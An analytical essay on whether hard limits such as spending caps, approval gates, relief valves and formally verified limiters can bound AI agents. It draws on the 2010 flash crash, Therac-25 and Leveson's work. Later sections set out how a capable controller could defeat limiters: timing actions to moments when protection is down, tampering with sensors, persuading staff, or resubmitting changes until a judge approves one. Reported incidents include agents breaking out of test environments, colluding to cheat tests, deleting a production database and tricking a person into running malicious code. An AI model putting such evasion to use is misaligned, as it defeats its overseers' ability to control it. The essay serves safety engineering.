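The argument for bounding AI with hard limits is that they work the same way whoever issues the commands, so they should restrain a highly capable controller as well as a simple one. It has five premises:

1. Every harmful effect the controller can cause passes through actuators that the limiter covers.
2. Engineers can state the harm in advance, in quantities that the limiter can measure.
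3. The system can reach a safe state, or a fallback controller can take over, in time.
4. The controller cannot alter the limiter.
5. The controller does not seek out the cases in which the limiter fails.

If all five premises are true, the limit bounds the harm however capable the controller is, apart from the limiter's ordinary failures. But a more capable controller can make a premise false, for example by finding a route to the harm that the engineers did not list. Tampering and searching for weaknesses matter only if a controller works against its limits. The premises about coverage, measurement and safe states can also fail if the controller is mistaken.

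### One valve or a whole computer

A furnace controller sets only the position of the gas valve, and engineers can list the harms the valve can cause. It can make the furnace too hot or too cold, or fill it with unburnt gas if the flame goes out. A temperature limit does not prevent unburnt gas from building up, but a flame detector that shuts the valve does. A more capable controller might use the valve better, but it could not cause any other kind of harm with it.

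Suppose a company lets an AI agent send email, run code and pay suppliers, but caps each payment at $500. The agent could still email the accounts department and ask it to pay an invoice for $50,000, or write a program that uses a different payment service. An email's effects depend on who reads it and how they respond, so nobody can list them in advance. A more capable agent is also more likely to persuade the accounts department, because it can write a better request.

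### How companies bound agents

Companies limit agents in three main ways. A permission list sets which tools the agent may use, an approval gate holds an action until a person approves it, and a budget caps what the agent may spend or how many actions it may take.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines all three in a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. The agents have no direct connection to the system that controls the servers, so they have to send every action through a gateway, which applies stricter rules to riskier actions.

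| Action | Development | Staging (a rehearsal copy) | Production (the live system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read data | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews it before it takes effect |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notifies a person | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Blocked |

Each approval covers one exact action and expires, so permission to restart one server does not let an agent restart another. The agents also have limits on spending, on tool calls and on the number of changes they make in a given period.

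Budgets also have an ordinary commercial purpose. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which argues for a spending ceiling on each run, cites an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends budgets to agents that delegate work to other agents. It proposes ceilings on six things, including computing cost, irreversible effects and the total damage the agents could do, and these ceilings can only fall as work passes down the chain. Software can count computing cost directly, but a ceiling on damage can be enforced only after somebody estimates how much damage each action could do.

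The limiter also has to check each action against the limit in force when the action is taken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the figure to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal that exceeds the new limit.

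An instruction to the agent is not a limit. In July 2025 an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent had acknowledged an instruction not to touch production, but *Bounded Loops* points out that nothing in the software enforced it. The paper also reports a similar defect in its own software that nobody could have detected from outside. It suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces the limit.

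Limits on commercial agents still depend heavily on the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that four often stopped to ask for approval. Claude and Codex also appeared to use AI reviewers for some actions, which spared users interruptions but gave them little insight into or control over the decisions. ChatGPT's agent mode controls a web browser, and Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for it. Browser actions are particularly hard to limit because a click can open a page, send a message or buy something.

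*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested whether setting rules in advance works better than answering constant permission requests. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so the decisions came back to them while the agent was working, and they approved many actions that went beyond their original requests. A rule set to "ask" is a soft limit, and it failed in much the same way as the warnings that Citigroup's trader clicked through.

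### Giving the agent fewer outputs

Defenders of hard limits can reply that nobody has to give an agent access to a whole computer. A company that wants an AI to handle refunds can give it a single function that credits up to $50 to a customer with an existing order. If the agent can't send messages or run code, its outputs are almost as easy to list as the furnace's.

If the agent needs several tools, the limit can apply to an effect instead of a tool. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) considers a support agent that needs approval for large refunds. If the threshold is $200, the agent could avoid approval by issuing ten $190 credits, for a total of $1,900, or by giving the customer a free upgrade of similar value. The proposed design requires approval for any action that transfers value to the customer, whichever tool the agent uses.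 This covers both cases if every tool that can transfer value is correctly labelled, but it could still miss an email that promises compensation.

Narrowing the task can therefore make the coverage premise true, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, a refund agent that cannot write to customers cannot ask them what went wrong. Much of the appeal of general-purpose agents is that they can use almost any website or program, which also makes their outputs hard to cover.

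### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

A limiter can cover every output and still measure the wrong quantity. For example, on 6 May 2010 a selling algorithm helped set off a crash in the US stock market while following its volume rule. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

The market was already falling when a mutual fund group began using an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was programmed to target sales of 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

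Limiting an algorithm's sales to a share of trading volume keeps it small compared with the market, but volume includes trades in which fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. Suppose the algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 20,000 contracts trade in one minute, it sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then resell those contracts to each other and volume rises to 60,000, the algorithm sells 5,400, even though no new long-term buyers have arrived.

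| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders start selling too, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but buy only about 200 more than they sell; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then recovers |
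| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |

By the time of the pause, the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The whole sale took 20 minutes. The same seller had previously taken more than five hours to complete a sale of the same size, using a mix of manual trading and algorithms that considered price and time. A fixed cap of 500 contracts a minute would have limited sales before the pause to fewer than 7,000.

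The pause worked without anybody having to diagnose the problem. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the pause began automatically when a cascade of orders threatened to move the price by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could place and cancel orders during it, but no trades took place until it ended.

Researchers disagree about how much the algorithm contributed. According to one analysis cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, the seller never placed orders that would execute immediately; according to another, half its orders were of that kind. US authorities later accused a London trader of adding to the fall with orders he did not intend to execute. The volume rule was weak regardless of how much the algorithm contributed, because it let one seller offload 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes in a market whose short-term traders never held more than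 6,000 between them.

A second crisis followed in individual shares, and this time safety limits contributed to it. Many firms' trading programs paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms withdrew that some shares had almost no buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the shares' earlier levels, some at a penny and others as high as $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

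### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that accidents increasingly arise from interactions among components that each work as specified. In her view, safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers can measure a valve's reliability on its own, but they can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what it connects to.

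One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor. It had only begun to increase the cooling water, so it held the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

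Commands that are individually safe can also prevent a vehicle from completing its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tested this in 108 simulator runs per safety system by giving a car faulty high-level commands, such as a route that skipped a required checkpoint. A Simplex design that checked only for physical dangers such as collisions detected none of the faulty missions, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete the mission raised the completion rate to 73%.

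That monitor worked because the engineers had specified the checkpoints, restricted areas and fuel budget in advance. It is often harder to specify what an agent must not do. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that needs to free up disk space and finds a backup folder labelled "active". The agent misunderstands the label and deletes its contents, which are the database's only active restore points. It has permission to delete files there, and the command is valid. A cap on the number or size of deletions would not distinguish this one from routine maintenance. *Frontier and agentic AI* (DFSA, 2026), a discussion paper from Dubai's financial regulator, similarly asks whether firms control the outcomes they intend as well as the actions they permit.

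He and Yu propose having a panel of different AI models judge each change. In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single AI judge approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while the panel approved 0.3%. But an agent can keep trying to get an unsafe change approved. If it submitted 100 different unsafe changes and the panel's errors were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 26%. The panel's error rate might also rise as agents became better at making unsafe changes look reasonable, so the panel cannot support a bound that holds however capable the controller is.

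Leveson's methods may help engineers identify limits they would otherwise miss. STPA, a hazard analysis based on her work, examines how the parts of a system control one another and which control actions could lead to a loss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that advanced AI needs this kind of analysis because its filters, monitors and other safeguards may interact in ways that analyzing each one separately would not reveal. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the approach to loss of control over AI, and notes that in other systems STPA has found hazards that less structured methods missed. But *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) regards it as an open question whether Leveson's approach works for systems that learn from examples instead of following written procedures.

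### Bounding exposure instead of intent

Engineers can set a limit on how much there is to lose without anticipating every cause of harm. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anybody predicting everything that might sink it. Similarly, a company can limit how much money an agent can reach without knowing why the agent would misuse it.

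*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes such a limit for agents that deal with customers. Each agent would have a fixed ceiling on the consequences of any action it takes without human approval, however confident it is. People outside the team that develops the agent would set the ceiling. The firm would also monitor the total across all its agents, because agents built on the same model could all make the same mistake after an update.

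Exposure limits work well for money, energy and other quantities that add up, but much less well for information. Suppose an agent can send at most 1 gigabyte of data out of a company each day. Copying a 1-terabyte database would take about 1,000 days, which would give staff plenty of time to notice. But the agent could send out a 20-character password almost immediately, and that could do just as much damage. The company can limit that exposure only by keeping the password away from the agent.

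Dulac and colleagues would generally favour that kind of solution. They rank protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Added protection can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. This supports giving an AI controller less access and keeping the limiter on its remaining access simple.

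### What "off" means

The English reactor's computer was designed to freeze the controls as a fallback, but doing so was dangerous once the catalyst was in the reactor. Whether a system has a safe state depends on the conditions that remain when it stops.

| System | What "off" leaves behind | A better fallback, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Process plant | Usually a cool, depressurised plant, but sometimes an unfinished reaction | Keep cooling until the reaction ends |
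| Aircraft | An aircraft in the air with nobody controlling it | A simple controller or a pilot flies it until it lands |
| Market | Investors who cannot sell what they hold | A short pause, followed by an auction to restart trading |
| Power grid | Homes, hospitals and water pumps without electricity | Disconnect some customers to keep the rest supplied |

Markets can tolerate a fairly long stop. In August 2013 a technical failure halted trading on the Nasdaq exchange for about three hours, and its main index closed slightly above its level at the halt.

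A power grid is harder because a shutdown is the harm its operators want to prevent. Disconnecting even one overloaded part can overload others. Suppose three identical power lines can each carry 100 megawatts and are each carrying 80. If a fault trips one line, the other two have to carry 120 megawatts each, so their protective devices trip them too and the whole area loses power. Automatically disconnecting 40 megawatts of demand would bring the two lines back to 100 megawatts each. Some customers would lose power, but the grid would keep running. Restarting it after a complete blackout can take many hours, partly because many power stations need electricity from the grid to start up.

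Turning off an AI agent stops it from issuing new commands, but its messages stay sent and programs it started may keep running. If it was halfway through moving a database, some records might be in the old system and the rest in the new one. DFSA's paper therefore discusses completing unfinished work and reconciling outcomes as part of recovery.

A fallback can also come too late. In the driving study, a monitor that checked only the current state of the mission had a detection rate of 41%. The car still completed no more missions than it did without the monitor, because many could no longer be completed by the time the monitor intervened.

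A safe state can disappear as people come to rely on the controller. A company that hands its customer support to an agent can turn the agent off in the first month and send customers back to its staff. After two years the staff may have left, and turning off the agent would close the support desk. If many companies did the same with essential services, turning off their agents would be more like shutting down a power grid.

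Designers can often make stopping safer by delaying actions that are hard to undo. In the purchasing example, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests a cooling-off period to give the buyer a chance to intervene. If a bank holds an agent's payments for 24 hours, turning off the agent and cancelling the queue stops every payment from the past day. Backups that the agent cannot reach protect data in a similar way. These measures add delay or expense, and delays don't work for tasks that need an immediate response, such as landing an aircraft.

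Designers can also divide a system so that one part can stop without the rest. Air traffic control, for example, divides the airspace into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes, which Dulac and colleagues say is part of the reason it is safe. A company could run separate agents in ten regions, so that turning one off would leave the other nine working. But if all ten used the same model, one fault might still force the company to stop them all.

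### Tasks that suit limits

Hard limits work best when a controller has few outputs and the effects of those outputs depend on physics or accounting, not on how a reader responds. The limiter should be able to measure the harm without relying on the controller, the harm should build up slowly enough for the limiter to act, and stopping should do little damage.

A limit also requires a gap between the commands needed for the work and the commands that cause harm. A furnace that needs its valve 60% open and becomes dangerous at 80% has a wide gap. An agent that writes to customers may have no gap that a simple limiter can measure, because a misleading letter can have the same length, recipient and timing as an honest one.

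| Task | Outputs | What a limiter can measure | Effect of stopping | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat a furnace | One valve | Temperature and flame | The furnace cools | Good |
| Give refunds of up to $50 | One payment function | Total refunded | Customers wait for staff | Good |
| Manage live servers | Many commands through one gateway | Number and type of changes, but not always their consequences | A change may be half-finished | Partial |
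| Act as a general assistant with email, code and a browser | Open-ended | Spending and number of actions, but not the effect of a message | Messages stay sent and programs may keep running | Poor |

A company can sometimes divide a job so that a hard limit covers part of it. In customer support, an AI agent could issue refunds of up to $50 without approval and draft replies to customers, while a member of staff checks and sends any reply that makes a promise. The refunds would have a hard limit, but catching a bad promise would still depend on how carefully that person read the drafts.

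## Whether limits hold against a controller that works against them

A $50 cap on refunds limits an AI agent only if the agent cannot raise the cap and does not look for moments when the cap is not working. The argument for hard limits assumes both in its last two premises. Those assumptions are reasonable for a stuck valve or a programming error, which does not react to the protection around it, but a capable controller might react.

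A controller can work against a limit without intending harm. Suppose a company trains a plant controller to maximise output, and every trip reduces output. If the sensor that triggers the trip sometimes reads low, training will favour whatever the controller was doing at those times, because the plant ran harder without tripping. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) connect such problems to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They warn that a safety rule may have to be very accurate to hold up against a system that is good at planning.

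### Random and deliberate failure

A protection with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.005 is out of action for about 44 hours a year on average. A random fault that happens on average once in five years will coincide with those hours about once in 1,000 years. A controller that could tell when the protection was out of action could cause the fault then, so the PFD would no longer describe the risk.

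How much the risk rises depends on what causes the 44 hours. In one plant, technicians bypass the protection for 44 hours a year to maintain it. In another, technicians never bypass it, but it has a 1% chance each year of failing unnoticed, and it then stays broken for half a year on average until the next test. Both protections have a PFD of 0.005.

| | Bypass of 44 hours every year | Hidden failure, 1% chance a year |
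|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault at a random time finds the protection down | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance that the protection is down at some point in a year | 100% | 1% |
| Chance that it is down at some point in ten years | 100% | About 10% |

The plants are equally safe against random faults, but the plant with the yearly bypass is a hundred times worse in the first year against a controller that can wait for the right moment. A bypass is also easier to find out about, because it usually appears in a maintenance schedule, while even the plant's staff don't know about a hidden failure. A company could remove most of this risk by handing the process to a conventional controller whenever technicians bypass the trip.

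A controller that could not tell when the protection was down might still cause the fault repeatedly. If it did so once a day for a year, and each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of finding the protection down, the chance of an accident would be 1 − 0.995³⁶⁵, or 84%. But the plant would trip each time the protection worked. If staff disconnected the controller after three unexplained trips, the chance of an accident would be only 1.5%. The rule for disconnecting a controller can matter as much as the reliability of the trip. Software checks that refuse a command without alerting anybody don't give staff this warning, so staff should count refusals too.

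Combining protections also helps less than the usual calculation implies, because it assumes that they fail independently. If two protections with a PFD of 0.005 did fail independently, they would be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. But a controller that can influence both is a common cause of failure. For example, if one AI system planned the maintenance of both, their outages might coincide far more often.

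Test results have the same weakness. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A capable system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Even the deliberate attacks on the X-62A's limits covered only what a pilot could think of and fly.

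### Sensors, software and people

A controller can alter a limiter by changing the limiter's measurements, logic or threshold. Engineers already look for shared equipment that could fail by accident, but if a controller works against its limits, they also have to identify what it could change on purpose.

If the controller calibrates the limiter's sensors or processes their data, it can affect the readings. Voting among three sensors does not help if all three send their readings through a computer that the controller can write to. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) suggests comparing several sensors and attaching cryptographic signatures to their data. A signature can show that nobody altered a reading after it left the sensor, but not that the reading was right.

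Shared software and networks are harder to assess. An analysis of random faults may treat a data link as harmless because a lost or garbled message cannot prevent a trip. But an adversary can send valid messages, including the ones engineers use to change the limiter's settings. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through its network and loaded their own code. The attack came to light after the controllers tripped the plant. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

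Using one AI model to check another raises a similar problem, because the two may not be independent. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI models began colluding to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that staff did not notice for weeks.

People can also change a limit, and a controller may be able to persuade them to do so. Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, and warn that giving a small group too much power makes that group a target. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has already seen agents take unauthorised actions in tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code.

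A controller could persuade people to loosen a limit without lying to them. Citigroup loosened its price control for a good reason and then left it that way for two years. If a controller's many earlier requests for a higher limit had all been justified, the next one would be hard to refuse.

Requiring two people to approve a change helps only if they judge it separately. If a harmful request has a 10% chance of convincing each of them and their judgements are independent, both will approve it 1% of the time. If both rely on the same analysis written by the controller, the figure could be close to 10%.

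### Limits without software

One reply to these worries is to use limits that contain no software. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a tank or pipe. The valve opens when the pressure P on the disc, multiplied by the disc's area A, exceeds the force F of the spring:

P × A > F

If the spring holds the valve shut with a force of 1,000 newtons over an area of 10 square centimetres, the valve opens at 10 bar. The controller can't change the spring by sending messages, so its skill at writing code doesn't affect the pressure at which the valve opens.

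Other limits of this kind are equally simple. They still depend on people, who can remove or replace them.

| Device | How it works | What it takes to defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | A spring gives way above a set pressure | Somebody tightens the spring or blocks the outlet |
| Mechanical stop | A metal block keeps a valve from opening past 60% | Somebody removes the block |
| Fuse | A wire melts when the current is too high | Somebody fits a larger fuse |
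| One-way data link | A light source sends data to a detector, with no equipment for sending anything back | Somebody connects another cable |

A one-way link lets a safety system report its condition without accepting commands, so the controller cannot alter the limiter over that link. But if the controller receives these reports, it could detect when the limiter is out of service. Engineers can avoid this by sending the data to the operators' displays instead of the controller.

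Designers may also need to make these devices larger. They commonly size a relief valve for one fault at a time, because unrelated faults rarely coincide. Suppose a relief valve can release 5 tonnes of gas an hour, and three feed valves can each admit 3 tonnes an hour. The relief valve can handle one feed valve stuck open, but not two. A single controller that commands all three could open them together, so the relief valve needs a capacity of at least 9 tonnes an hour.

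### The Therac machines as a test

The Therac-25 is the best-documented case of what can happen when a manufacturer replaces hardware limits with software. The older Therac-20 shared software faults with it, but independent circuits made them only a nuisance. Leveson and Turner describe a Therac-20 at a Chicago teaching centre whose fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week when a new class of students started using it, then stopped tripping for months. A physicist there found that the trips followed unusual sequences of edits to the treatment settings.

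On the Therac-25, a related editing fault contributed to two fatal overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in 1986. The operator corrected the beam type within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed the change. The Therac-20's protective circuits worked without any information about editing errors.

Another fault in the Therac-25 illustrates the difference between chance and a deliberate search. Before each treatment, the software repeatedly tested whether the machine was set up correctly. It kept a counter in a single byte, which holds only the values 0 to 255, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass. Zero meant that the position of one part did not need checking, so the program skipped the check. In January 1987 an operator in Yakima, Washington, happened to press a button when the counter was at zero, and the patient received a massive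 overdose. A person pressing the button at an arbitrary time would rarely hit that moment, but a controller that could count the passes could have timed its command to coincide with it.

The Therac-20 is strong evidence that hardware limits can contain software faults nobody has found. It is weaker evidence that they can contain a capable adversary, which, unlike a software fault, could search for gaps in the interlocks or ask a technician to fit a larger fuse.

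### Limiters with a proof

Many limits need software, because a spring cannot add up a fund's open orders or predict an aircraft's path over a mountain. For these limits, another option is to prove mathematically that the limiter's code is correct, a method known as formal verification. A proof covers every input in its scope, including those that ordinary testing never tries. An attempt to prove that the Therac-25 checked the part's position on every pass would have failed at the 256th pass and exposed the fault.

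Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending this method to everything a dangerous AI might use, from drones to the machines that make DNA. Their scheme would work as follows for the water tank.

1. People write a specification, for example that the water never exceeds 90°C.
2. An AI writes a program to control the valve and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof.
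4. Secure hardware runs the control program only if the proof passes.

A proof is easy to check even when it is extremely hard to find. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. The AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker. People then have to understand the specification and the checker, but they don't have to trust the AI or understand its proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proving safety properties is probably the only way to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But failing to find a proof does not show that a flaw exists, because the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. A limiter without a known proof may therefore be sound, although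 nobody can be sure of it.

Dalrymple and colleagues develop a broader version with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification within that model. When a complete proof isn't feasible, the verifier may put an upper bound on the probability of harm. They suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as making AI chips with a remote kill switch and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials.

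### What has become cheaper

The effort needed to write proofs used to be a major obstacle, but it has fallen sharply. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this project took a few weeks, and Claude also patched bugs it found.

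The proofs cover 239 entry points, which are specific ways of calling the libraries' code. They show that, for any input smaller than 64 megabytes, the programs finish without crashing, making a memory error, or failing a built-in check. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a model of the processor and the Linux operating system. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

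*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the proof code at a billion lines, far more than anyone could read. Confidence in the result therefore depends on the checker and on the properties the team chose to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed this division of labour when proofs on this scale were not yet feasible.

A small, simple limiter is a good candidate for such a proof. But a proof that the code never crashes would not reveal a threshold set too high. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification, model and assumptions becomes the hard part. Their company sells verification services and so benefits from this view, but the limitations of Anthropic's results support it.

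### What a proof assumes

As with run-time assurance, a valid proof guarantees the limit only if its model's assumptions hold for the real system. Starting to close the tank's steam valve at 88.5°C provably keeps the water from exceeding 90°C if the water warms by at most 0.1°C a second. If hotter steam warms it by 0.15°C a second, the water gains 2.25°C while the valve closes and reaches 90.75°C.

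Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one in a million chance of error each second, that probability is 92% for a day but only 55% for a week. The calculation also requires ε to stay the same for the controller in use, but a controller that sought out situations where the model was wrong would encounter them more often.

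Critics of the ambitious version doubt that anybody can build adequate models of the systems that matter most. Engineers formally checked part of the computer system that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, but they checked the design of the electronics, not the landing. Proving that a DNA synthesizer could never make anything harmful would require a model of how new viruses affect the human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered just 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

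A buyer would also need to know that a machine matched the design in its proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden additions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose adding sensors that detect tampering and erase the device's cryptographic keys. But they note that an attacker could then disable the device by triggering those sensors, which would be dangerous in a machine that has no safe state.

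*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further, arguing that it would be impossible to prove an advanced AI safe even if it were. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suggests that a change in our understanding of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate enough for the conditions in which AI operates. The objection is also much weaker against a small limiter, since a proof about a steam valve does not have to describe the AI that commands it. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, values formal verification as one of several methods but argues that many papers claim too much for it.

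The defenders also reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues add that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out dangerous plans, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. That may be true, but people would need the model before they faced the dangerous AI. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that one way of turning an AI's knowledge into code that people can verify may require human-level AI, which some researchers think would be too late.

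People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking the specification against a whole set of possible human behaviours instead of predicting one. This could work for a drone that must avoid pedestrians whichever way they walk. For an agent that writes emails, the set would have to include readers acting on bad advice, so the verifier might block almost every message.

### Which controllers a limit can bound

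Tegmark and Omohundro hold that limits can restrain an AI of any capability if proofs cover the whole system, including its hardware. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that human-level AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is. If the critics are right that nobody can establish such bounds for a general-purpose system, this rule would effectively ban general-purpose AI at human level.

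A narrower position is that limits hold only when the controller does not work against them. The reliability figures for process plants support only this position, because they come from random failures and ordinary mistakes. On this view, a company would need separate evidence about how its AI behaves before relying on a limit's probability of failure on demand (PFD), and the limit would mainly protect against errors.

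An intermediate view is that a limit can hold against a hostile controller if the limiter is physically out of its reach. This leaves disagreement about what counts as reach. A furnace controller that can only set the position of a gas valve cannot tighten the spring on a relief valve, however capable it is. If it can also send messages to the maintenance staff, it could ask one of them to tighten the spring.
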